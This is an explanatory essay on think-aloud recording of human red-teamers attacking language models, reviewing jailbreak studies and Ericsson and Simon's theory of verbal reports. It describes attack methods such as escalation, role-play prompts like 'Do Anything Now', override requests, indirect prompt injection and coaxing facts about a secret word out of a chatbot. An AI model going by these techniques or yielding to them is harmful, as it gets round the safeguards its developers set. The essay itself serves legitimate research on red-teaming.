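# Think-aloud recording of human red-teamers, and whether narration changes their attacks

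## What do red-teamers do, and what could their spoken thoughts add?

Red-teamers attack a system on purpose so that its owners can fix weaknesses before somebody exploits them. In think-aloud research, people say what goes through their minds while they work on a task, and a researcher records them. Recording red-teamers this way would show why they tried one attack on an AI system and dropped another, which the saved conversation leaves out. It might also change their attacks, because talking takes attention and encourages people to justify themselves.

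In AI, a red-teamer is a person who deliberately tries to make a system fail or break its rules so that its developer can fix the weakness. The system is now usually a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to answer what a user types. *STAR* (2024), a proposal for testing language models, traces the name to Cold War military simulations in which a "red" team attacked and a "blue" team defended. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the practice spread from war-gaming to computer security, where red teams simulate break-ins, and then to AI.

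### Refusals and jailbreaks

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. A refusal can be as short as "I'm sorry I can't help with that", quoted in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a report on the UK government's AI Security Institute. The training also makes models refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, covers this over-refusal alongside harmful compliance. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure too.

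A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. OpenAI's system card uses the word only for prompts that get round the model's own refusal training. Anthropic, in a post on its Claude Fable 5 model, uses it for unusual ways of prompting that bypass the safeguards, which extend beyond the model itself. Separate AI systems called classifiers run beside Fable 5 and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block some harmless requests too, as a safety margin. According to SecurityWeek, Fable 5 also hands sensitive topics to an older, less capable model.

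The refusal a red-teamer sees may come from the model's training, a classifier, or a different model altogether. Its wording may not show which, and the sensible next move depends on the source.

### How a manual session runs

A session starts with a goal, often set by someone other than the red-teamer. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Instructions for people typically open with an objective, may suggest topics or kinds of attack, and often list what is off limits. Some goals are as loose as making the AI behave badly, while others name a single risk area and divide it into subcategories. The time allowed ranges from thirty minutes to two weeks.

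The red-teamer then makes an attempt, which is either one message or one fresh conversation sent in pursuit of the goal. Studies differ on which they count, and the choice changes the score. A success rate therefore means very little unless it comes with a definition of an attempt and the number of attempts it covers. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. In another test in the same document, planted instructions had an 8.5% chance of succeeding against GPT-6 Astra at least once in 15 tries.

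After the model replies, the red-teamer has to judge the reply. This is hard because a reply can fall between a flat refusal and full compliance. It may be vague or partial, or it may look forbidden but be wrong. Oathout and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts, scoring the request separately from the response, and having experts decide whether the output is dangerous. People still disagree about whether an attack worked. In June 2026, for example, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a claim that somebody had jailbroken Fable 5 soon after the model's launch.

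In the last step, revision, the red-teamer rewords the message, changes the approach, opens a new conversation or gives up. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes the whole loop as propose, score, select, update. A strategy is the idea that guides one or more attempts, as distinct from their wording. One strategy can guide many messages, and strategies are hard to identify from a transcript because the same message can serve several of them.

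Red-teamers spend more of their time revising failed attacks than they used to. In the security company Gray Swan's first public contest, in 2024, contestants broke some models within minutes. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT. A session that long consists largely of failed attempts and decisions about what to do next.

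### Who does this work in late 2026

Some skilled red-teamers are amateurs. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and that its community grew to about 15,000 people. The latest contest offered $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, with vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements. Government testers work at the AI Security Institute. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) describes a Microsoft alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts. Independent researchers can use a reporting programme to send Anthropic the jailbreaks they find.

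Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer and fewer people are both able and willing to red-team. The targets have shifted from mostly chatbots to agents, which browse the web and take actions for a user, and attacking agents takes more technical skill.

Machines, meanwhile, do much of the attacking. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained against defending models. OpenAI tested it on a replica of an earlier contest in indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and people succeeded in 13%. Nine months earlier, *The Attacker Moves Second* had described people as often the most effective attackers, so the ranking has reversed for this kind of attack.

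The contest did not involve persuading a chatbot over a long conversation. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* listed long exchanges and instructions hidden in images among GPT-Red's weak points, and noted that human testers kept catching things it missed. Human testers may not keep that advantage, since by September OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra with automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns.

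People still contribute mostly at the start and end of the process, by deciding what is worth attacking and judging the results. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) wanted human experts for the "cold-start", when a field has no data or templates for an automated tool to build on. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) puts the discovery of new risks first among the benefits of red-teaming, and gives the example of a speech model that unintentionally imitated the user's voice. According to the studies of practice reviewed in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), automation widens coverage but lacks the contextual nuance and ethical reasoning to identify real-world harms. People also supply attacks for automated tests, as in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which draws its attacks from public contests.

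If humans' part in red-teaming increasingly consists of noticing and judging, a record of typed messages captures less and less of it.

### Two messages and a secret word

A session log is the time-stamped record of messages, replies, edits and screen activity. Logs are plentiful, with 8.5 million red-teaming conversations counted on Gray Swan's tracker. Even a toy case shows what logs leave out.

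Suppose a developer gives a chatbot a secret word and instructs it never to reveal the word. The red-teamer's first message asks for the word outright, and the chatbot politely declines. Forty seconds later she sends a second message, asking how many letters the word has. The log holds both messages, the refusal between them and the forty-second gap. At least three lines of thought could have led her there:

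- She believes the instruction protects the word itself but not facts about it. She means to collect facts until she can guess, and the length is the first one.
- She suspects that a filter blocks every message that mentions the secret word, whatever the message asks. The number doesn't interest her. She wants to see whether a dull question draws the same refusal.
- She has no theory about the rule at all. She thinks a chatbot that has started answering will tend to go on answering, and she picked a question it would probably find easy.

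The chatbot replies that the word has seven letters. If she was following the first line of thought, she has made progress towards the word. If she was following the second, she has ruled out a crude filter but made no progress. If she was following the third, the number is irrelevant and it matters only that the chatbot answered. Her third message might not show which one she was following, because a request for the first letter would fit all three. A researcher who labels the second message "indirect question" has described its wording correctly but still doesn't know her strategy.

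*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) inferred participants' strategies from their jailbreak attempts, while *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) identified strategies through interviews.

A developer can block a successful message without knowing what its author had in mind. But that knowledge helps in choosing a broader repair, because the three lines of thought call for different ones: a rule that covers facts about the word, a better filter, or training on longer conversations. They would also lead to different next attacks. Someone teaching a newcomer, or building an automated attacker that starts where a good human would, needs the idea behind the message more than its wording.

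### What narration could add, and what it could disturb

Narration might reveal the red-teamer's hypotheses about the model. A remark like "It's guarding the word, not the length" takes two seconds to say and is enough to identify which of the three cases the log contains. Narration might also show whether she attributed a refusal to the model's training or to a classifier, and whether she thought the reply left an opening.

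Spoken thoughts could also reveal attacks that a red-teamer considered and rejected. She may never type them, and then no log, however detailed, can show whether she rejected them or never thought of them. People reject ideas for many reasons, some of them moral. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a think-aloud study with 11 red-teamers, participants were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they worked under a first-person framing.

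Logs also don't show why a red-teamer stopped. She may have run out of time or ideas, found the material upsetting, or become convinced that the model would withstand further attacks, and the log would end the same way in each case. Only the last reason is much evidence about the model, though it is still her opinion.

Researchers can collect red-teamers' thoughts in two ways. In concurrent thinking aloud, people say their thoughts while doing the task. In a retrospective report, they describe their thoughts afterwards, sometimes with a replay of the session to remind them. Both methods can have problems with veridicality, which is how accurately a report matches the thinking it describes. For example, a red-teamer looking back on six hours of attempts may well describe following a plan when they were acting on a series of hunches.

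A separate problem is reactivity, which occurs when asking people to verbalise changes how they do a task or how it turns out. An account given afterwards can't change a finished session, although a red-teamer who expects questions may work differently. Concurrent thinking aloud catches thoughts while they are fresh, but it can disturb the work. How much it does so probably depends on what the researcher asks for, since voicing words already in mind is less demanding than explaining oneself.

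Asking red-teamers to think aloud adds an instruction, and there is some reason to worry that even small changes to instructions affect attacks. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacker and attack method fixed and varied only the instructions, testing 45 versions across 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they spelled out definitions of harm. However, the attackers were language models, and the study didn't vary whether they were asked to think aloud, so the result doesn't directly apply to human red-teamers who narrate their work.

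The secret-word case shows how narration could distort an attack. Suppose the red-teamer, working silently, would have asked about the letters on a hunch. With a microphone on, she has forty seconds to fill, so she gives a reason. After saying it aloud, she might notice that the reason is weak and send a better message, or she might feel committed to it and send five more messages on an idea she would otherwise have dropped after one. Her narration may be accurate in both cases, but it describes attacks she would not have made without it. Listening more carefully to the recording won't reveal the change, because there is no silent session to compare it with.

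## What have studies of human red-teamers recorded so far?

Researchers studying how red-teamers find attacks have mostly asked them afterwards or read what they typed. A few have had them talk while they worked. The method matters because recollections, transcripts and live commentary can point to different origins for the same attack.

### Interviews with early jailbreakers

Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* in December 2022 and January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist, and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

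The interviewers recorded 1,603 minutes of video, a little under an hour per person, and marked more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts. From these they listed 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They use "strategy" for a general approach, including some idea of when and why to use it, and "technique" for a concrete move. For example, "escalating" is a technique within the strategy "persuasion and manipulation".

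One participant used an absurd example to explain escalation: getting the model to plan how to convert all matter on Earth into paper clips. He would start by asking how to get more paper clips, and the model would suggest building a factory. Then he would ask for a thousand tons, then a million tons, and so on. Someone who read only the first few messages would see dull business questions, but in the interview he explained the plan that connected them.

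He was describing what he normally does, though, and he had tried it many times in several ways. His account summarizes many conversations and leaves out how he first discovered that asking for a little more each time worked, including whether he reasoned his way to the idea or found it by chance.

Red-teamers sometimes get their attacks from other people. One participant who had published a collection of jailbreaks was anxious to tell the interviewers that most of the examples were other people's work. Another described group chats in which people borrowed and varied one another's ideas. A log wouldn't show any of this, because a borrowed message looks the same as an original one.

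Interviews are a much weaker source on failed attempts. Most participants kept no organised record of their prompts or the replies, so they had little to check their memories against. When asked whether any model would misbehave if pushed, one participant couldn't think of a time he and his colleagues had failed. That may well have been true in early 2023, when models were far easier to break, but his answer doesn't show how many attempts each success took. Another participant described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Someone coming out of that state probably can't say much about why they chose each message.

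### Why a demonstration is not a search

After their first interview, Inie and colleagues decided that concrete examples would make the conversations more productive, so they began asking participants to share their screens and attack a model live. They call this an "anchoring think-aloud method for uncovering tacit knowledge". Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but can't readily put into words. They don't report how many participants agreed to demonstrate an attack.

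A live demonstration resembles thinking aloud during an attack, except that the person giving it often knows how it ends. If an interviewer asks the red-teamer described earlier to show how she works, she will probably repeat her question about how many letters the chatbot's secret word had, because she remembers that it got an answer. She will explain that the chatbot is more likely to reveal facts about the word than the word itself. She is unlikely to repeat the other ideas she tried that afternoon, and she may have had no theory when she first asked the question.

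The interviews also left too little time for an attack, since they lasted under an hour and covered participants' motives, their goals and how they judged success. Excluding the professionals, most participants estimated that they spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on a single attack, and occasionally a whole day.

The interviewer's presence also changes what people say. Someone showing a task to a visitor tends to teach, choosing a tidy example and giving reasons for each step, when alone they could mutter half a thought and move on. Those reasons may be good, but the person may have thought of them only while explaining.

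Demonstrations sometimes turn into real searches for an attack that works. Developers were changing their models constantly, and participants saw attacks stop working from one week to the next. If a familiar attack fails during the interview, the participant has to improvise, and the recording captures their decisions as they make them. Researchers studying how people discover attacks could mark those moments and analyse them separately, but the list of 35 techniques combines attacks that participants remembered with attacks they performed.

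By the time *Summon a Demon and Bind it* appeared in the journal *PLOS ONE* in January 2025, many of the techniques it demonstrated no longer worked on the most popular models. The study is therefore a poor guide to what would break a model in late 2026, and is now most useful for what participants said about how they worked.

### Logs keep the failures

For *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI has long since superseded, to help write a believable fake news story. They recorded every prompt and reply with a time stamp, so the logs can show what an ordinary person tries first, which interviews with enthusiasts can't.

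Participants rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The researchers classed those at 5 or below as novices and the rest as experts, then split each group in two and let only one half use ChatGPT to help design attacks, which made four groups of 23. Everybody had unlimited tries and could stop at any point. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples, because these might have shaped what people wrote.

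In the logs, 39 of 46 novices began by simply asking for the fake story, compared with 11 of 46 experts. These plain requests all failed. Many novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too. Experts scored higher overall. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to people's best results.

Interviews could not have produced those counts, because people don't remember their failures in that detail. The logs contain at least 766 failed attempts, enough for Yu and colleagues to use later as material for testing an automated attacker.

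Yu and colleagues say the experts tended to skip the plain request because they were familiar with ChatGPT's restrictions. They also noticed that novices disguised their requests in more varied ways, and suggest that the novices had seen fewer published jailbreaks that might have narrowed their thinking. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from the log. An expert might equally have skipped the plain request because it seemed too obvious for a study of jailbreaking.

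An open-ended survey at the end revealed two strategies that nobody had tried during the sessions. One was to offer the model a choice between the forbidden request and a far worse one, in the hope that it would pick the lesser evil. The other was to move gradually from a harmless request to the forbidden one, much as the paper-clip enthusiast did. Yu and colleagues tested both and found them less effective than other approaches.

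The rules of the experiment may explain why nobody tried the gradual approach. Participants had to put each query in a separate conversation so that earlier messages wouldn't affect later results, but a gradual attack needs several messages in the same conversation. We can't tell from the survey whether the rules were the reason, because people who wrote down an idea afterwards may have thought of it during the session or only when they saw the question.

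### What a technique label leaves out

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, collected more conversations from fewer people. They had 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attack Minerva, a small Italian-English language model, in two-hour sessions. The students worked in groups on nine tasks, including making the model reveal a hidden word. They produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three adversarial messages in each. Only 185, or roughly one in seven, succeeded, even though Minerva was small and had none of the safeguards that surround a commercial model in 2026.

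The researchers then labelled each conversation by hand with the techniques it contained, often several. Just over half involved some kind of pretending, such as giving the model a role to play. In another 110, the students used no technique and simply asked, which worked seven times.

As in the secret-word case, the labels don't record how a student came to write a message. In 22 conversations, for example, students used versions of "Do Anything Now", a widely shared prompt that tells the model to play a character without restrictions. A conversation gets the same label whether the student chose the prompt after working out that the model was weak against role play or pasted it in because it was famous.

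The labels also don't explain why a student gave up on one conversation and started the next. Students averaged 28 conversations each, so they must have made many of their important decisions between conversations. Giarrusso and colleagues plan to collect longer conversations and look more closely at how attacks develop over time.

One remedy is to ask the attackers to explain their strategy. Giarrusso and colleagues point to another dataset, *Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks*, which was labeled using red-teamers' own notes on their rationale and strategy. Such notes are inexpensive to collect and can cover thousands of attacks. But a red-teamer may not have had a strategy, and the form may prompt them to supply one anyway. Turning the notes into reliable labels is a separate problem.

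### Combining a log, notes and an interview

The fullest record comes from a South Korean study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). It asked 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul to draw out a model's prejudices against their own group. Many Koreans regard this group as less able than graduates of Seoul's prestigious universities. The researchers expected people who had lived with this stereotype to recognise subtle forms that outsiders would miss.

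Each participant had a 20-minute introduction, 45 minutes of red-teaming on a model of their choice, a rest with an optional guided meditation, and an interview of 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers recorded the whole video call. Participants also filled in a form for every attempt, meaning a whole conversation. They saved the transcript, marked the decisive passages, rated how harmful the reply was and explained the rating.

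On that form, participants explained why they had judged a reply harmful, but not why they had sent the message. OpenAI's instructions to outside red-teamers have much the same emphasis. According to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, red-teamers usually record the prompts and replies, the type of problem, a risk level and how they decided on it, and any context that would help others understand the issue. A developer needs this information to fix a fault, but someone studying how people discover faults would also need to know why the red-teamer sent those prompts.

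The interviews supplied much of the missing information. One participant had built an attack around a parent who interviews a private tutor and then disparages the tutor to a friend. The participant had worked as a tutor and had heard from older students that parents in some districts wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. The participant got the idea for the attack from wondering whether people really talked like that.

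Participants also described using their own discomfort as a guide. When a reply made them as uneasy as a real insult had, they took it as a sign that they were close to something and pressed further. A log would record the follow-up question but not the feeling that prompted it, so a researcher might reasonably guess that the wording of the reply had suggested the question.

The 20 participants made 82 attempts. They rated 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to call. Attempts averaged nearly seven exchanges, and the longest took 26. Most participants struggled at first and improved quickly after their first success. One said she kept returning to the examples at the start and learned how to do it as she went along.

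Kim and colleagues had given everyone templates for six strategies, and most participants kept them open in another window throughout, which complicates the findings about strategy. The most popular strategy, giving the model a prejudiced character to play, was one of the six, and 17 of the 20 participants used it. The researchers added one new category, in which the attacker pushes the model towards more aggressive and emotional language. All nine attempts that used it succeeded, but nine attempts by seven people are too few to rank it against the other strategies, particularly since the attackers judged their own success.

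The templates show how much an organiser can shape a study's findings about red-teamers. Kim and colleagues published theirs, but Feffer and colleagues point out that organisers of in-person exercises may clarify the task in conversation, and that the final report may omit those exchanges.

### Distress

Kim and colleagues also measured how the work affected participants, using questionnaires before and after the 45 minutes. Distress, which participants rated from 0 to 100, rose on average by about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect by the usual conventions. Negative emotions rose by nearly as much. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their group and thought less well of the group itself, though the second change was only just statistically significant. Their personal self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly.

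Five of the 20 participants reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a sense that their own future might not turn out well. One participant said the model seemed to speak for all of society because it had learned from what everybody writes. No one reported lasting distress, but the researchers did not track participants long-term.

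Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of attacking a stereotype about oneself from the effect of reading offensive text for 45 minutes. They also turned away seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested particular risk, so the results may understate the effects of the task when recruitment is less careful.

Participants had mixed feelings about the work that a log would not show. Fourteen wanted more time. Successful attacks left people both proud and hurt, and some felt relieved when an attack failed, because the model had defended them. One person whose attempts all failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly presented themselves as inferior to provoke the model, though in a log the session would only look unproductive.

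Some of the recorded material is directly relevant to which attacks people make. One participant hesitated to write prompts that conflicted with her values and felt guilty about claiming other people's experiences as her own.

Participants also found the work hard, rating their effort at 8.4 out of 10 and the mental demand at 7. Part of that load may have come from the research itself, since they were copying transcripts and explaining ratings while they attacked. Asking them to talk as well would have been an additional task.

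### Why researchers ask instead of watching

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues considered observing red-teamers at work for their 2026 study of how people make red-teaming datasets, since logs lack reasons and memories lack detail. They chose interviews instead, partly because companies keep this work confidential and academics usually do so until they publish. The researchers also argue that observation can catch habits that people don't notice in themselves, but makes it harder to learn the reasons and trade-offs behind what they do.

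That second argument applies to watching people work in silence, not to having them think aloud.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twelve had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones. To discourage people from describing an idealised version of their work, the interviewers read each person's published papers and dataset descriptions beforehand and asked about specific decisions. *Organization Matters* quotes a more general question, which invited red-teamers to explain their strategies for testing and mitigating harmful content. Asking about specific decisions is better because questions that broad tend to produce a summary of good practice.

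Published datasets usually omit some of the evidence their makers had. One participant used automated filters to pick out adversarial prompts from existing conversations, then kept only those that had drawn a harmful reply. This removed the failed attempts, which would show what people tried before they succeeded. Another participant found that most of the more than 100 harmful actions listed in a well-known dataset were rewordings of the same ones.

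The participants' view of their task helps explain these habits. Twenty of the 22 thought of red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and thought the important things were how much of it they covered and how often they succeeded. People who see the task this way have little reason to note why someone thought of a prompt. Nineteen worked only with single messages, so their data couldn't show how one attempt led to the next.

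The number of attacks also limits how closely researchers can study each one. One participant had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats and said that hiring people to read them all was infeasible. Kim and colleagues had 82 attempts to study and could ask each person about their attacks. Nobody has yet found a way to ask every person about their attacks in a competition that large.

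### Talking during the attack

Two recent projects come closest to recording red-teamers' thoughts as they occur, both while participants tried out a new AI tool. The tool in *PersonaTeaming* rewrites attacks in the voice of an invented character. Its suggestions encouraged participants to think in new directions even when they didn't follow them closely. That would be hard to learn from a log, which would contain the suggestion and the red-teamer's quite different message but nothing to connect them.

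The interview plan in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* allows fifteen minutes for one or two attacks. The moderator encourages participants to say what they are looking for, what they expect to find, and what seems useful, confusing or missing, then asks whether the AI assistant led them to strategies they would not otherwise have considered. This suits a tool's designers, who want opinions about it, but is less suited to studying how people attack when left alone, because the moderator asks them to step back and evaluate. Participants can also only guess what they would have considered without the assistant.

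The table sets the studies side by side according to where their reasons come from.

| Study | Record of the attacks | Who gives the reasons | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Summon a Demon and Bind it* | Memories and live demonstrations | Red-teamer, to an interviewer | Mostly long after the attack |
| *Don't Listen To Me* | Time-stamped prompts and replies | Mainly the researchers, by inference | After the session |
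| Giarrusso and colleagues | Conversations with technique labels | Nobody | Never |
| Kim and colleagues | Video, transcripts and forms | Red-teamer, to an interviewer | Within hours |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | Published datasets | Dataset maker, to an interviewer | After publication |
| *PersonaTeaming* | Work with an AI tool | Red-teamer, aloud | During the attack |

By late 2026, no study, at least among preprints, seems to have compared narrated with silent red-teaming of language models. The available evidence on how talking affects thinking comes from other kinds of task and from a psychological theory that long predates this kind of red-teaming.

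## When should thinking aloud leave thinking unchanged?

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gives the standard answer, which is that talking leaves thinking unchanged as long as people say only what is already on their minds. Many psychologists at the time distrusted anything people said about their own thinking, even though their laboratories recorded a participant's spoken "yes" or "no" as hard data. Introspection, in which trained observers described the workings of their own minds, had fallen into disrepute, and behaviourists had rejected most other talk along with it.

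Ericsson and Simon wanted to treat all speech in an experiment as behaviour that a theory has to account for, like a reaction time or an eye movement. They argued that a psychologist who records speech needs a theory of how people produce it, just as a physicist who weighs something needs at least a rough theory of the balance.

### From attention to speech

In their model, the senses hold sights and sounds for a moment. Long-term memory holds an enormous amount for years, but storing something new there takes eight to ten seconds of attention, and retrieving it also takes time. Short-term memory sits between them and holds whatever the person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at once, with new items pushing out old ones.

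When a person notices or recalls something, it enters short-term memory. From there, they can either say it or use it in the next step of the task. Once it has been pushed out of short-term memory, they can report it only if it reached long-term memory and they can retrieve it.

Mental arithmetic shows how detailed a think-aloud report can be. Someone adding 3 and 4 recalls 7 from memory and has no steps to report. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 has to keep in mind a carried 3, then 315, then the rest of the sum on the way to 765, and can say each of those aloud. They still can't say how they knew that seven fives are thirty-five. According to Ericsson and Simon, the shortest steps people can report last a second or two. Recognising something familiar takes less than a tenth of a second, so people can report only the result.

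Suppose the red-teamer trying to get the secret word sees at a glance that the chatbot's reply is a stock refusal. She can say "stock refusal", but to explain how she recognized it, she would have to go back and study the wording, which she wouldn't otherwise have done.

### Three levels of talk

People can talk during a task in three ways. They can say something unrelated, such as counting backwards while solving a puzzle, in which case the talk and the task compete. They can say whatever the task brings to mind. Or they can be required to say particular things in a particular form, which changes the task because they start attending to whatever helps them meet that requirement. Researchers who ask people to think aloud hope for the second kind of talk.

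Whether they get it depends on how much work lies between having the thought and saying it, which Ericsson and Simon divide into levels.

At **Level 1**, people say aloud thoughts that are already in words. The words are already in short-term memory, and saying them aloud makes no further demand on it, so the order of the thoughts and the speed of the work should not change.

**Level 2** is putting into words a thought that took another form, such as an image. Translating it takes time and a little mental capacity, so the work may slow down, and some thoughts will go unspoken when the task is pressing. But the person learns nothing new by naming what they saw, so their next thought should be the same as if they had stayed silent.

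**Level 3** covers talk that requires selecting, explaining or inferring. Drivers who have to report every traffic hazard must keep checking whether what they notice counts as one. People who have to explain a move must think about how it relates to other things, and those relations enter short-term memory, where they can influence the next move. This kind of talk can change the course of the work, for better or worse.

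Saying a reason aloud should make little difference if the person would have thought of it anyway. The effect of asking for reasons therefore depends on what people think when nobody asks, which the researcher doesn't know. Ericsson and Simon suggest using the size of the effect as a clue to that silent thinking. This is clever, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because any talk that changes nothing can be classed as Level 1 or 2, and any talk that changes something as Level 3. To test the theory fairly, experimenters have to settle the level from the instructions before they look at anyone's performance.

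### Practice and memory load

With practice, people stop passing the intermediate steps of a task through short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which typically makes it about ten times faster but hides its inner workings. A novice red-teamer may have to work out whether a reply is a refusal and be able to narrate that reasoning, while a veteran recognizes a refusal immediately. In their practical guide *The Think Aloud Method*, Van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994) describe experts who can't explain how they found the right answer, and recommend choosing tasks too difficult to do by routine.

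In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) reported that expert performers do voice planning, evaluation and reasoning when they think aloud. Experts leave out only the routine parts, and a session made up largely of failed attacks has many parts that aren't routine. Still, silence about a step is poor evidence that it didn't happen. In a 1945 remark that Ericsson and Simon quote, the psychologist Karl Duncker said that a protocol can be trusted for what it contains but much less for what it leaves out.

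Heavy memory load causes a different problem. The 1980 article treats it as a reason for gaps in the record, because people who are struggling tend to stop talking or say less. In 1984 the two psychologists expanded the article into a book, *Protocol Analysis*, and warned that load can also affect the task. People often remember partial results by silently repeating them, as they would a phone number. Speech that interrupts the repetition can make them lose those results. Even Level 1 talk could then do harm, which is an exception to the claim that it leaves thinking unchanged. Ericsson and Simon's *Protocol Analysis, revised edition* (1993) added a review of newer evidence on how giving reports affects thinking and how complete the reports are.

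A red-teamer is partly protected from losing track while she narrates, because the conversation stays on her screen. But she has to remember her untried ideas, and if she has three in mind and has to talk about the first, she may well forget the third.

### Sorting a red-teamer's remarks

Here are five things the red-teamer might say during the secret-word attack, supposing that her chat program shows blocked messages in a grey box.

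| Remark | Level | What it takes to say it |
|---|---|---|
| "How many letters... are in... the word" (while typing) | 1 | Nothing extra: she is about to type those words |
| "Grey box again" | 2 | Naming something she saw |
| "That's my third indirect question" | 3 | Reviewing her own attempts and sorting them |
| "I'm asking about length because people forget to protect it" | Probably 3 | Finding a reason that a listener would accept |
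| "It's guarding the word, not the length" | 1, 2 or 3 | Depends on where the thought came from |

A researcher would most like to have the last remark, but nobody can classify it from the words alone. If she thought it in those words before asking her question, it is Level 1. If she had a wordless sense of where the gap was and then found words for it, it is Level 2. If she made up a theory on the spot to fill the silence, it is Level 3. The remark about people forgetting to protect the length is a little easier to classify, but even a remark with "because" in it can be Level 1 if the reason was what made her ask.

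Trained judges have the same trouble. When six researchers at MeasuringU, a usability consultancy, timed how long people in recorded tests spent at each level, their figures differed, often because the definitions were ambiguous. They were also unsure how to treat the pauses between remarks.

### "Keep talking" and "why did you try that?"

If the researcher says "Keep talking", the red-teamer can go on voicing whatever comes next, because the prompt gives no hint about what to say. If the researcher asks "Why did you try that?", she has to give a reason. She must turn from the chatbot's reply to her own last message to look for one, and if she never had a reason in mind, she has to make one up.

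The question also affects later attempts. People may change how they work to have an answer ready next time, and Ericsson and Simon add that a question can serve as a hint about which parts of the task matter. A red-teamer who expects to hear "why?" after every message has an incentive to send messages she has good reasons for, and may stop sending those she would have tried on a whim.

Pointed questions also produce weaker evidence. If the researcher asks a red-teamer, "Did you think a filter was blocking you?", she could say yes without having had that thought. If he instead asks what she thought was blocking her and she says a filter, the evidence is better, though his question still implies that something was blocking her. The best evidence is her saying "maybe it's a filter" unprompted while she types.

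In the classic approach, researchers don't ask for motives and reasons, and Ericsson and Simon found that people generally don't offer them unasked. Someone who studies red-teamers because logs lack reasons could therefore follow the instructions perfectly and get a recording full of remarks like "grey box again". The recording should include the red-teamer's plans and her guesses about the model, because she attends to them as she works. It will mostly lack her justifications, so the researcher will have to infer her strategy from fragments.

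### The recommended procedure

Van Someren and colleagues recommend starting with a quiet room, a comfortable chair and a glass of water, since talking for hours is hard on the throat. The researcher then explains that the study is about how people solve problems, not about hidden emotions, and promises confidentiality. This promise matters for the data as well as for ethics. Their example is a physics student who solves problems by trying formulas at random, knows there is a neater way, and would rather nobody found out. Red-teamers who work by trial and error could easily feel the same.

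The instruction should be short and neutral, telling people to do the task and say aloud whatever comes to mind. The *think aloud design kit*, a script from a University of Edinburgh course, also includes instructions not to plan or try to explain what they say, and to act as if they were alone. In *Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving*, the experimenter asked participants not to do any extra thinking, think differently or filter their thoughts.

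Van Someren and colleagues advise against the phrase "tell me what you think", because people may think they are being asked for their opinion. People may also conclude that only proper reasoning counts and keep quiet about ideas that just occurred to them, which would be a serious loss for red-teaming.

Participants then practise thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon suggest multiplying 24 by 36, which should produce scraps such as "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". This shows people that they don't need to explain what they are doing or make much sense. Van Someren and colleagues prefer a practice task fairly close to the real one. They suggest a riddle in which a bottle of wine costs £5, the wine costs £4.50 more than the bottle, and the participant has to work out the price of the bottle (25p). If people start analysing their own methods, the researcher corrects them during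 practice to avoid interrupting them later. Most people get used to talking within a quarter of an hour. Those who don't are unlikely to provide a useful recording, and Van Someren and colleagues advise stopping at that point.

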